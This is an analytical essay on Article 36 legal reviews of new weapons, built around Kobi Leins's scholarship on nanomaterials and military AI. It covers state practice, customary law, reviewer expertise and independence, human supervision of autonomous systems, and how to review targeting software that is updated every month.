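# Kobi Leins on Article 36 legal reviews of new weapons and AI-enabled military systems

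## What Article 36 requires and how far states comply

An Article 36 review, also called a legal review or a weapons review, is a check that a state makes before using a new weapon to find out whether its use would break international law. The name comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added rules on international armed conflict to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The Protocol is part of the laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, which limit how the parties to a conflict may fight. Some of these rules are set out in treaties, which bind the states that have joined them. Others are customary international law, which binds states without a treaty because states generally follow these rules and accept them as law.

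While governments were drafting the Protocol, some of them wanted an international body to judge new weapons. The idea won little support, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) of the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. Article 36 instead requires each state to review its own new weapons. No international authority oversees these reviews, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2015) pointed out. In *Legal Review of New Weapons* (2017), the legal scholar Natalia Jevglevskaja traces the article mainly to Germany and the United Kingdom and suggests German military regulations in force since 1961 as a possible model.

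Kobi Leins is an Australian scholar of international law and disarmament. She managed programmes in humanitarian law, human rights and disarmament for the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which monitors compliance with the Geneva Conventions. Her doctoral thesis at Melbourne Law School, *International Law Applicable to the Use of Nanomaterials in War* (2020), and her book *New War Technologies and International Law* (2022) work through a model review of weapons that use nanomaterials, materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre. She has also been a research fellow in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, and ADM+S's *Dr Kobi Leins*, a profile from an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, lists her as a technical expert on international AI standards. In the thesis she argues that existing law covers most new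 military technology, with environmental protection as the main gap. In her view, states need to apply that law, and they do so through weapons reviews.

### The elements of the duty

Article 36 requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or "any other rule of international law applicable" to that state. The drafters defined none of the key terms. States interpret them differently, as shown by the answers to a questionnaire that Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) sent to the authorities of nine states for *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*.

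Article 36 covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, from early research to the decision to issue it to troops. States must review the weapons they buy as well as those they build. W. Hays Parks, for many years a senior law-of-war adviser to the US Army, held that a government must review a weapon it acquires even if another government has already done so, according to a post on captured weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*. Leins notes that selling or transferring a weapon does not in itself require a review, though one may be prudent. For research with military potential, she puts the threshold for review at the point where someone overtly considers the technology as a means or method of warfare.

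A weapon is "new" under Article 36 if it is new to the state. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Interpreting Article 36*, includes weapons entering a state's arsenal for the first time, state-of-the-art technology, and older systems that the state adapts in ways that change their use or effects. Parks also counts captured weapons that an army formally reissues to its own soldiers. Changes made at the front are harder to classify. A post on field-modified weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) discusses the hand grenades that Ukrainian troops fitted with fins and dropped from commercial drones. It proposes asking whether a change affects the weapon's mission, purpose or performance. Under that test, making a gun more durable doesn't require a new review, but altering an artillery round to scatter submunitions does. Leins would treat any weapon that incorporates nanomaterials as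 new.

"Means" are the weapons and equipment used to fight, and "methods" are the ways in which fighters use them. Neither term has a clear boundary. Germany counts any object that directly influences offensive or defensive capabilities as a means, even if it is not a weapon. The US Navy excludes launch and delivery platforms such as ships and aircraft. An unarmed aircraft could therefore need a review in Germany but not in the United States. Methods receive far less attention than means. By 2017 the Dutch commission had reviewed only one, and US policy does not specifically require reviews of methods, although military lawyers advise on them. Germany and the United Kingdom hold that Article 36 does not apply to nuclear weapons, a position both recorded when they ratified the Protocol.

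The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol limits the phrase "in some or all circumstances" to a weapon's normal or expected use, so a reviewer does not have to imagine every possible misuse. A few weapons, such as blinding lasers, are prohibited outright, and their review ends quickly. Most weapons are lawful in one setting and unlawful in another, so reviewers usually attach conditions. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Dutch commission has approved very few weapons or ammunition types without conditions. In Belgium, a military academy department fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and modelled the impact numerically. The review commission used the results to suggest lawful ways of using such weapons and to recommend guidelines on safe distances.

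The ICRC's guide, *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, explains that a review for compliance with "any other rule of international law" must cover every treaty and customary rule that binds the state. States differ on which rules they consider. Belgium checks weapons against the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, while US reviewers usually leave human rights law out. Norway considers rules that it expects to come into force soon, but Belgium does not. States also differ over the Martens Clause, a provision first adopted in 1899, under which principles of humanity and the public conscience continue to protect people in war where no treaty rule applies. The Belgian commission keeps the clause in mind without considering it separately, and New Zealand does not specifically consider it. Leins reads "any other rule of international law" about as widely as anyone. Her model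 review has a chapter on environmental law and another on human rights law, in addition to its treatment of the laws of war.

### What the drafters left open

Article 36 does not specify who should carry out a review, what steps to follow or whether anyone else may see the result. The ICRC's commentary infers only that a state must set up some internal procedure. The nine states in the compendium have set up quite different procedures, and their findings carry very different force.

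| State | Formal review since | Force of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1974 | Advisory; the requesting authority can appeal to the government |
| United States | 1974 | Legal opinion from an authorised attorney; no single procedure |
| Netherlands | 1978 | The Minister of Defence decides, and the decision binds the armed forces |
| Norway | 1994 | Advisory, with significant weight in practice |
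| United Kingdom | 1998 | Formal written legal advice |
| Belgium | 2002 | Advisory, usually followed |
| Switzerland | 2007 | No purchase without confirmation that the weapon is lawful |
| Germany | 2015, with reviews in another form before | Binding unless overruled |
| New Zealand | In place by 2017 | Binding, with no appeal |

Sweden and the United States began legal reviews of new weapons three years before Additional Protocol I existed, as Leins notes, and the United States has never joined the Protocol.

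Very little of this work reaches the public. The US Department of Defense classifies its review records, which contain company data as well as military secrets. Belgian records are unclassified, but only officials with a need to know may read them, and the Dutch rule is similar. Sweden and New Zealand are more open because their freedom-of-information laws let people request documents. Denmark published its regulation on reviews in 2018, which lets outsiders see the rules but not the results. The campaign group Article 36 lists on its *Weapons reviews* page a September 2015 post with "Virtually no public scrutiny" in the title. Ten years later, Goussac and Liivoja still found publicly available state practice relatively limited. They argue that a state can be open about how it reviews weapons even when it cannot reveal its conclusions.

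### How many states review their weapons

In 2006 the ICRC could name nine states that had confirmed to it that they had a review mechanism. SIPRI later put the number of states known to have a formal one at fewer than 20. The most careful count is in Jevglevskaja's 2021 book, *International Law and Weapons Review*, which found at least 20 when the Protocol had 174 parties. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) gives "fewer than 20", but takes that figure from a 2019 article, The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*. Because the figure predates Jevglevskaja's count, it is not evidence that practice has declined or stagnated.

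The evidence is stronger for some of the twenty states than for others. Nine come from the ICRC's list: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jevglevskaja interviewed the reviewing authorities of Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland. The remaining seven (Argentina, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Italy, Mexico and Russia) are included largely because their governments said in talks on conventional weapons that they respect the article or carry out reviews. Such statements are weaker evidence than a committee with a founding order and a list of members. Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, so even if all twenty count, they include only eighteen of its 174 parties, or about one in ten.

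Leins describes the same practice more generously. She writes that among the "specially affected" states that produce or purchase weapons, "many do undertake Article 36 ...". "Specially affected" is a term from customary international law, which gives extra weight to the conduct of the states with most at stake in a rule. Her claim holds up well for producers, since the twenty include the United States, Russia, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Israel, all major arms exporters. It is much harder to defend for purchasers, because nearly every state with an army buys weapons and most have shown no sign of a review procedure.

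"Weak practice" is accurate only in the sense that few states have shown that they review their weapons. The leading arms makers do not ignore the duty, and some states may review weapons without disclosing it. Hardly anyone outside the ministries can judge whether the existing reviews are any good.

Since Leins wrote, autonomous weapons have prompted Australia to convene government experts in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to compare their review methods. Eight states attended the April 2024 meeting in Sydney, but Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the practice of legal review "remains far from universal". Officials again presented their national procedures at the Geneva meeting of March 2025, summarised in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). These meetings spread know-how among governments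 that are already interested, but other states are sceptical. Jevglevskaja records India as doubtful about Article 36 reviews in general, and China and Brazil as doubtful about their use for autonomous weapons.

### Does the duty bind states outside the Protocol?

In 2021, twenty-two states were not yet bound by the Protocol, including India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. Leins argues that they must still review their weapons. She reasons that every state, whatever treaties it has joined, may use only lawful weapons and only in lawful ways, and that a robust review is "the only way" to comply with that effectively. She concludes that the requirement to review is itself customary law. In support, she cites an ICRC guide that treats reviewing new weapons as part of applying the law faithfully and responsibly. She also reports Jevglevskaja's objection that Article 36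 is not custom because there is too little state practice and too little sign that states feel legally bound. She ultimately calls the question "moot" because states need reviews to comply with the laws of war either way.

The middle step of that argument is weak. A duty to use only lawful weapons concerns what a state does on the battlefield, and a state can meet it without any formal review. A small army might buy only rifle types that dozens of other armies have used for decades, rely on the supplier's assessment, as many states possibly do, or ask a military lawyer at the moment of use. With an untried technology, any of these would be risky, perhaps reckless, but the state would break the rule on use only when it used an unlawful weapon. Similarly, a driver who never has the brakes checked may break an inspection law but does not thereby break the law against running people over. One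 could also argue that Article 36 would have been superfluous if the wider duty already contained it, though treaties do sometimes spell out what was implied before.

Leins's own account of custom makes her argument harder to sustain. Earlier in the thesis she explains that a customary rule needs both state practice and states' acceptance of it as law, and practical necessity is neither. Her example, the United States, does review its weapons, but the Lieber Institute's post on modified weapons reports that US officials told SIPRI they regard reviews as a best practice and do not consider them required by customary law. Israel similarly calls reviews the best instrument for keeping its weapons lawful but stresses that Article 36 does not bind it.

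The question is nearly moot for parties to the Protocol, because the treaty binds them anyway. For other states, it determines whether a government that skips a review has broken the law or only departed from good practice, and whether it could drop its review policy without being accountable to anyone.

Buchan offers a better argument for roughly the conclusion Leins wants. He begins with the case that customary law requires reviews. So many states have joined the Protocol that few remain outside it whose practice could establish a separate customary rule, which lawyers call the Baxter paradox. Courts have sometimes overcome this problem by treating very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom, especially where successive treaties repeat a rule, and Buchan finds a review obligation as early as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. He weighs this case against the gap between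 the number of states bound and the number known to comply, and against the fact that the only two non-parties known to review, Israel and the United States, do not accept that custom obliges them.

He then turns to Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and … ensure respect" for the laws of war, and which is also customary law. The ICRC made the same argument in 2019. Because ensuring respect requires active steps, it can support a duty to check weapons in advance more easily than a ban on using unlawful weapons can. Buchan therefore concludes that a state must review a weapon before fielding it. One can object that a state may choose its own means of ensuring respect, though a state that fields an untested weapon without asking whether it is lawful would struggle to show that it had done so. Jevglevskaja's chapter *Weapons Review Obligation under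 Customary International Law* rejects even a narrower customary duty of this kind, while other scholars, including William Boothby, accept one.

The duty Buchan derives is, as he insists, narrower than Article 36. It covers only the laws of war and begins just before a state fields a weapon, whereas the treaty duty begins while the state is still studying it. Leins's model review depends on what Buchan's duty leaves out, especially environmental and human rights law, to which she devotes two chapters. A state that is not party to the treaty could meet Buchan's duty without considering either body of law.

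## When to review, who should review, and advice during use

Leins had several years and the published science to work from when she wrote her model review, but a defence ministry has to review a weapon while people are still building it or negotiating to buy it. She thinks ministries tend to start these reviews too late, leave too much to lawyers and take technical advice from people with a stake in the weapon. She also wants expert advice to continue after the review, when commanders use the weapon.

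### When research becomes a weapon

Leins sets the threshold for review at overt consideration as a means or method of warfare, which leaves out most research. But in *New War Technologies & International Law* (2022), a Carnegie Council podcast about her book, she argues that by the time anyone openly treats a project as a weapon, it is "almost too late because so much has been invested in its use". The claim is plausible but hard to test, because states classify most of the records that would show whether earlier investment swayed a reviewer.

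Her example comes from a defence conference, where she met a scientist studying how to stop enzymes in the human body from working. Enzymes drive the body's chemical reactions, and blocking one can kill, which is how nerve agents such as sarin work. When she asked whether he had thought about how the research would be used, he replied that it was really interesting research.

By Leins's own threshold, the scientist's work needs no review, because nobody has openly called it a weapon. The word "overtly" weakens the threshold, since a researcher who never thinks about military use, or a funder who prefers not to write it down, can put off the review indefinitely. A lawyer could still help at this stage. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows work on toxic chemicals for medical and protective purposes, so the lawyer would first ask what the research was for, which the scientist had apparently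 not considered.

Buchan sets the threshold earlier, counting it as "study" of a weapon when a state funds a university to research and develop one. The review at that point can be light, but it should become more thorough if the project moves into development. It can be shorter again when the finished weapon enters service. The Strategist reported in 2019 that the ICRC also advises states to start as early as possible. In a 2023 podcast from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, Leins asks whether to review when the military gives a university a grant or only just before the weapon comes out. Staged reviews would let a state do both. The first review would also come while cancelling the project was still cheap, which addresses much of her worry about money.

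It remains unclear which grants should trigger a review. In the thesis, Leins describes the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where about 30 faculty members from a dozen departments worked with more than 100 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on lighter equipment, better protection from blasts, detection of chemical threats and medical treatment. Little of that is weapons research in Buchan's sense, although some of it might need a review under Germany's wider definition of a means of warfare. Military funding alone is therefore a poor trigger, because it would lead to reviews of bandages and miss a weapon that began with a civilian medical grant.

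Leins leaves open what obligations an army has for the research it funds. One possible rule would require funders to state the military uses they foresee in each grant, and to alert the reviewers if those uses include harming people or destroying things. Funders would then have to address in writing the question that went unasked in the enzyme scientist's case.

### What a bullet test cannot measure

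In the United States Studies Centre podcast, Leins illustrates traditional reviews with a test still used in Switzerland, in which testers fire a bullet into fat and trace the damage. They get a result immediately and can repeat the test. Nanomaterials that may stay in the body for years can't be tested this way. Much about their effects is unknown, and civilian researchers hold most of the existing knowledge of their toxicity. When Leins looked for research on nanomaterials and the health of military personnel, she found only one article, from 2006.

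Leins therefore wants scientists and engineers on the review team alongside the lawyers. She cites a swimming robot modelled on a stingray and powered by light-activated cells to show how many fields one device can involve. Its makers included engineers, biologists and a fish specialist. A lawyer reviewing a weapon built that way might not know whom to ask about what. She expects lawyers to learn enough science to ask good questions, and scientists to think about how someone could use their work for hostile purposes.

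Backstrom and Henderson's *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) similarly argues that developers need to know the relevant law, and that lawyers need to know how forces will use the weapon so that they can help write sensible instructions for it. Leins quotes the two authors' view that a reviewer must also understand how engineers design, produce and test a weapon. To show why testing matters, one of their footnotes cites a 2008 report for the US Department of Defense, which found that target-recognition software had worked in the laboratory but proved unreliable in the field, with real data. A lawyer who saw only the laboratory scores might have approved the software, whereas an engineer would probably have asked where the test data came from. Backstrom and Henderson have both kinds of expertise between them. Lawfare's *Readings* introduces Backstrom as an engineer and Henderson as the author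 of a major treatise on targeting law.

None of this advice was new when Leins gave it. The ICRC's 2006 guide, which Buchan quotes, already described involving experts in health, arms technology and the environment as "essential". The ICRC's best practice also includes technical training for military lawyers, according to The Strategist. Leins's complaint must therefore be that states do not follow the advice, and her evidence for that is thin. She told the United States Studies Centre that she had approached some review experts and found "a lack of understanding about what they don't know". The Belgian commission, with its firing tests, does not fit her picture of lawyers working alone, but those tests involved projectiles, so they don't show whether the commission could assess a nanomaterial.

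Even a well-staffed team can't supply knowledge that nobody has. If no one knows what a particle does after ten years in the body, a toxicologist can't tell the reviewers, who still have to decide. Buchan argues that, for artificial intelligence, technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that the system is predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers should impose strict conditions or, where conditions are not enough, refuse approval. The same rule would also work for particles. Leins is less definite. She draws a parallel with the precautionary principle in environmental law, which calls for caution where serious harm is possible but uncertain, and she accepts that research will go on in the meantime.

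### Experts with a stake in the weapon

People who understand a new weapon well enough to judge it have often worked on it or know those who did, because the specialist fields are small and the military funds much of the research. In the Carnegie Council interview, Leins mentions a US centre for military nanomaterials that nobody can enter without a security clearance. An expert who gets the clearance, and perhaps a grant, can see the work but also has a reason not to upset the sponsor.

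In 2017 Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, told Leins that reviewers should know a technology without belonging to the group that proposes it, and the two discussed how hard such people are becoming to find. Lawyers can have a similar conflict of interest, since many reviewers have traditionally been legal advisers in the force that wants the weapon. Leins would have someone assess a project's first specifications, before the weapon exists, to see whether the people behind it are in a position to review it properly.

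Her demands for more expertise and more independence conflict, though perhaps less than she suggests. Experts on how a weapon affects the body are often not the people who know how it works. A civilian toxicologist who has never seen the weapon, for example, could assess the particles it releases if the ministry disclosed what they were.

Leins also wants scientists outside the review to act as a check. She borrows the ICRC's "web of prevention", in which legal controls, codes of conduct and scientists' own awareness reinforce one another. The ICRC has called for at least one compulsory session on risks, law and responsibilities in every university course in chemistry and the life sciences. Leins would like a similar appeal to people who work with nanomaterials. In the Carnegie Council interview, she also calls for whistleblower protection so that scientists can object to what they see. She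 has little faith in university ethics boards because she thinks they have no idea how some of this research will be used.

These measures could stop a project before anyone calls it a weapon, which a formal review under her threshold cannot do. But a scientist who recognises a danger needs somebody to tell, and Leins does not say in the interview who that should be. A university chemist could go to a dean or a journalist, while someone in a classified laboratory might commit a crime by doing the same.

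### Advice on the battlefield

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to help military commanders apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol and decide how to teach these rules to the troops. Leins treats this duty as a continuation of the weapons review, since the lawfulness of most weapons depends on how forces use them. Buchan gives the example of an incendiary weapon that a reviewer approves for use against structures and vehicles but never against people, so someone has to check at the moment of attack that the vehicles are empty.

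Leins would add scientific advisers to support the lawyers during conflict, because no lawyer can also be an engineer, a biologist and a chemist. For example, if a commander wants to use an explosive containing metal nanoparticles near a reservoir, the lawyer can explain how the law protects the civilian water supply, but needs a chemist to say whether the particles would reach the water and how long they would stay there.

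Article 82 does not require any of this. It mentions only legal advisers and limits their advice to the Conventions and the Protocol. A state could review a weapon against human rights and environmental treaties, as Leins wants, and still have no duty under Article 82 to advise its commanders on those treaties. If ministries struggle to find independent specialists for reviews at home, they will also have few to send to a war.

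Buchan would have more of the review done beforehand. He doubts that commanders and their lawyers can review complex technology in the field, where they may lack the knowledge and a practical way to reach experts. Teams at home would assess the weapon and give commanders conditions for its use, for example as a checklist. This is cheaper than Leins's plan, but a checklist covers only what the reviewers foresaw. A specialist on a secure line could advise on anything else, which might meet most of Leins's concern. However, she wants the advisers on the spot because she thinks the context of use matters more than ever.

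Her proposal matters most where states skip the formal review, because the lawyer in the field would then be the only legal check on the weapon. Buchan reports that most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations, would accept advice from a legal adviser instead of a formal review.

### Enough law, poor procedure

In 2020 Leins wrote that states "should always conduct Article 36 reviews" of weapons that include nanomaterials. Three years later she told the United States Studies Centre in a podcast that these reviews are "no longer fit for purpose". The two statements are consistent because she objects to who carries out the reviews and when, not to the rules that reviewers apply. In the same podcast she says that "there's a ton of law that exists" and that calls for new law are often a way to deflect from it.

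She had not changed her mind much, since the thesis already called traditional reviews "necessary, but not sufficient". In 2023 she was answering a question about nanotechnologies, and the phrase she used then is too strong if applied to all reviews, because a reviewer can still learn a good deal about a bullet by testing it.

States could make most of the changes Leins proposes without a new treaty. Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so a minister could immediately add a toxicologist to the review committee. This suits Leins, who regards treaty-making as painfully slow, but it also allows a state to keep a poor procedure indefinitely.

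Secrecy weakens another argument in the thesis even more. Leins expects that states' weapons reviews will produce commentaries and interpretations that help later reviewers, but a secret review can help only the ministry that wrote it. Even if the existing rules are good enough, states will not develop the shared understanding of them that she hopes for unless they publish at least some of their legal reasoning.

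### Secrecy, cost and delay

Leins admits that military secrecy makes open peer review much more difficult. Backstrom and Henderson point out that militaries also divide up classified information, so a lawyer with a clearance may see only part of a weapon's capabilities. They ask lawyers, engineers and operators to work "cooperatively and imaginatively" to overcome this, which is more an encouragement than a method. Buchan reports that France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures and agree on best practices, but this would still not allow an outside scientist to check a review's findings.

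Reviews of complex weapons are also expensive. SIPRI warned in 2015 that testing weapons with autonomous features takes significant technical and financial resources, and recommended that states share information to reduce the cost. When the Carnegie Council interviewer asked Leins how to improve compliance with weapons treaties, she said almost every answer comes down to funding. She acknowledged that many smaller states have joined such treaties without the capacity to carry them out.

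Weapons reviews are especially awkward for a small state that buys its arms abroad, because it still has to make its own legal assessment. It could base that assessment on another government's test data, and sharing would probably help most here. Some states may never face the hardest cases. Leins recalls a three-day conference on new technologies at which one delegation concluded that its country would never have most of them and would go back to basic weapons.

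On delay, Leins says only that the speed of development "should not be an impediment to thoughtful review". That is unlikely to persuade an army at war that is waiting for a weapon it needs. Her own worry about timing suggests a better reply, which is that a review that begins with the first grant runs alongside development and can find a legal problem while engineers can still change the design. Starting early would not help a ministry that has to buy a finished weapon within weeks and can consult only tests that others have already done.

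## Autonomous weapons and other military AI

A ministry can usually review an artillery shell once, but software keeps changing after the sale, so a ministry that buys it in a hurry may face the same legal questions again a month later. Buchan sorts military AI roughly into two kinds. Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend actions, such as possible targets, to people who then decide. Decision-making systems act without further human input. The best-known example is the autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. States have not agreed on a single definition of the term.

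Leins has worked on new military technology since at least 2016, when she wrote the handbook chapter *Emerging technologies of warfare* with Rain Liivoja and Tim McCormack. Between 2021 and 2024 she co-wrote three short essays on AI, automated killing and targeting data. A fourth, the Lieber Institute's *The Future is at the Edges* (2024), mentions technology only as one of several subjects that deserve a more central place in debates on the laws of war. She has written a model review of nanomaterials, but none of the four essays takes an AI system through an Article 36 review.

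### Existing law and the word "AI"

Leins told the United States Studies Centre that much existing law applies to AI, as it does to nanomaterials. This general claim is hard to dispute. For example, forces may attack only military targets, whether a person or software selects them. But she did not work through how the rules apply to any particular military system, which is mostly what reviewers disagree about.

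Leins is also wary of the label "AI". She said even a simple spreadsheet can do immense harm, citing Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients. From her corporate work on data ethics, she expects that if a company reviews only AI, its data scientists will start describing complex systems as basic modelling. A defence ministry that set up a special review for "AI weapons" would probably meet the same evasion. She would have reviewers look at every system at the outset, including the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the ways someone might repurpose it.

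### Can a person supervise the machine?

Governments often promise that a person will keep "meaningful human control" over a military system, or will at least be "on the loop", watching it run and stepping in if something goes wrong. Leins and Anja Kaspersen, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, criticize this promise in the Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021). They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a false alarm, as an example of supervision that worked. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, understood how the machine could fail and had the power to override it.

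They doubt that anyone supervising a modern system would be so well placed. No single person understands all of its sensors, data and code. Many systems act too fast for anyone to object, and remote operators also face network delays and missing information. People who watch a largely autonomous machine get bored and tend to assume that it cannot fail. As automation spreads, fewer people keep the skills to notice when something is wrong.

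Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A person can stop a machine without understanding every component, just as a train passenger who sees a fire can pull the emergency cord without knowing how the brakes work. But the operator of a targeting system may see only what the system displays. Speed is a serious problem in missile defence, where operators have seconds to act, and much less of one when an air force considers a list of buildings over several days. Boredom and misplaced trust could affect operators in both cases.

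Leins and Kaspersen do not discuss weapons reviews, but if human oversight often fails, as they argue, a reviewer cannot approve a system merely because a person supervises it. The reviewer would need evidence that the system's supervisors catch errors, given the screen they use and the time they have.

This inference matters because reviewers who have doubts about a weapon often turn to human control as a remedy. Buchan lists direct human control at all times among the conditions they might impose on an unpredictable system. Jevglevskaja, in the Lieber Institute's *Same but Different* (2024), imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly fishing boats for hostile vessels during testing. She suggests that the review might require extra identification equipment or human intervention before any attack. Human intervention would help only if the person could recognise a fishing boat without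 relying on the weapon's faulty classification.

She also explains why autonomous weapons make reviews more demanding. Reviewers traditionally examine the weapon itself and presume that its operator will obey the law of targeting, which includes the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know when or where it will strike, so reviewers have to consider those duties in advance. On Leins and Kaspersen's argument, adding a supervisor would restore the old presumption only if the supervisor had the time and information to make a real decision.

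### Who answers for the data

In July 2023 the US Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual. Under the new text, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In the Lieber Institute's *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, Leins and Helen Durham, a specialist in humanitarian law, examine the phrase "available information" because private companies own and manage more and more of that information. They mention Elon Musk's satellites in Ukraine and the data firm Palantir, which they say increasingly offers to make judgement calls.

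The essay consists mostly of questions. Leins and Durham ask who is responsible if a company's satellite data are wrong, whether commanders can be expected to know how to question them, and what happens if someone has tampered with them. They also worry about what companies will do after a war with facial recognition trained on civilians.

Additional Protocol I at least partly answers the question of responsibility. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and a contract with a satellite company does not transfer that duty. How much checking is feasible is less clear when the company will not explain how it processed the images. Weapons reviewers could settle some of this beforehand by asking where the data come from and who has tested them, though Leins and Durham do not propose this.

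### Software that changes every month

In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry licenses software from a private company. The software compares satellite images, drone video and phone records, and lists buildings that the enemy is probably using. An analyst checks each entry and passes the convincing ones to an officer, who decides whether to attack. The company updates the software every month.

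Buchan would count this software as a means of warfare, which he defines as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He classifies two systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas this way, even though people made the final decisions. Gospel identifies buildings as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside his definition.

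The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means of warfare in general, so its lawyers would have to ask whether the software is an integral part of a weapon. Buchan thinks Israel's Iron Dome as a whole meets that test, because one continuous process runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. The invented software probably doesn't, because its list goes through an analyst and an officer before a bomb is dropped. Jevglevskaja reports that opinions differ on whether such systems need a review, but she thinks it may be "cavalier" to skip one on the grounds that an operator makes the final decision.

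The legal scholar Damian Copeland proposes a functional approach that avoids the argument over labels. Goussac and Liivoja summarise it in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Reviewers identify what a system does, ask whether international law regulates any of those functions, and check that the system can comply. The invented software helps people decide whether a building is a military target. The laws of war regulate that decision closely, so the software needs a review whatever the ministry calls it. This approach would also address Leins's worry about engineers who relabel their systems.

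In *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026), Goussac and Liivoja support this wider scope by citing the duty to ensure respect for the laws of war. That duty is not limited to weapons, means and methods, or to the period before use. Even on Buchan's narrower reading, it covers the laws of war, the rules that matter most for a list of targets.

Article 36 applies only to "new" means of warfare, and few ministries could hold a full review every month. Buchan would require another one after a material change, for example if programmers modified software that defends a network so that it could attack the enemy's. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano take a similar test from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025). Significant changes call for a new review, while minor ones that do not affect how the system operates do not. They admit that the boundary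 is hard to define. For the invented software, it might look like this:

| Monthly update | Likely effect | Full review again? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer map display | None on which buildings the software lists | No, unless analysts now overlook warnings |
| Retraining on images from another region | Unknown until someone tests it | Only if the pattern of errors changes |
| Lower threshold for listing a building | Longer lists with more civilian buildings | Probably |
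| Individual people added as targets | A new function that raises other legal questions | Yes |

Retraining is difficult to handle because nobody can tell whether the change is material without testing the new version. Every update therefore needs some check, even if it doesn't need a full review. Small changes can also add up, so the ministry should compare each version with the last one it reviewed rather than with the previous month's.

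Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews, which Buchan quotes, says that the review of autonomous weapons will expand to cover their whole life, including "in-service use". Buchan rejects continuous review because he thinks only a material change makes a weapon new. In practice the two positions may be close, because a ministry could run the same tests automatically on each update and call in the reviewers only when the results moved outside limits they had set. Jevglevskaja suggests that a legal adviser near the operation might handle updates that keep a system within the scope of its earlier review. She warns that this adviser may lack the manufacturer's documents and the technical expertise needed to review bigger changes.

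The company will probably offer the ministry an accuracy figure, which can mislead. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 buildings in a district are military and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It lists 38 of the 40 military buildings as military, but also 48 of the 960 civilian ones, so more than half of the list is wrong. If the analysts reject nine in ten of these mistakes, about five civilian buildings remain. If they reject only half because they are tired or trust the software too much, 24 remain.

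The laws of war do not specify an acceptable error rate. But a reviewer needs to know whether the analysts miss five buildings or 24 to judge whether the ministry is doing everything feasible to verify its targets. The tests must therefore include the analysts, working at the pace the ministry expects in war.

The reviewer also needs to know how the software performs in places that its training data did not cover. Goussac and Liivoja warn that many AI systems are brittle, meaning they perform worse when conditions differ from those in training, and that tests under normal conditions may not reveal tampering. Buchan describes an enemy altering the appearance of a school bus so that software misidentifies it as a military vehicle. He adds that a good test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement".

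An attack can be unlawful even if the target is correctly identified. Another Israeli system, Where's Daddy?, tracks people to their homes, where a strike may also kill their families and neighbours. Buchan wants the review to require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack.

The company holds much of the evidence the reviewer needs. Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, possible liability, classification and a shortage of technical expertise among the obstacles to getting it. Since the ministry still has to make its own assessment, it would do best to demand the test data before it signs the contract, while the company still wants the sale. It could also keep some test images that the company never sees, so that nobody can tune the software to pass the test.

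Somebody would still have to interpret the results every month. Jevglevskaja points out that armed forces regularly rotate their staff, which makes it harder for a review team to remember earlier decisions. Civilian specialists who stayed in their jobs might do better, if the ministry could find some independent of the company. Leins wants these specialists to work together from the start. In her corporate work, separate teams reviewed security, privacy and ethics in turn, and by the time a project reached the ethics review, many people just wanted to tick the box.

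### National reviews or a treaty

Australia relies heavily on national reviews, which are attractive because a state can act at once under rules that already bind it. Australia's guide allows a reviewer to find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to listed conditions of use. In 2022 Australia joined Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in proposing principles and good practices for autonomous weapons. Buchan cites these for their advice on legal reviews.

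Goussac and Liivoja, who have spent years helping states improve their reviews, consider these reviews essential but insufficient. Reviewers apply existing law, so they cannot decide how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of AI states should rule out. Two ministries could buy the hypothetical software, and one might require two analysts for each building while the other let a single officer approve whole lists. Both could find the software lawful, and if they kept their reviews secret, neither would learn that they had disagreed.

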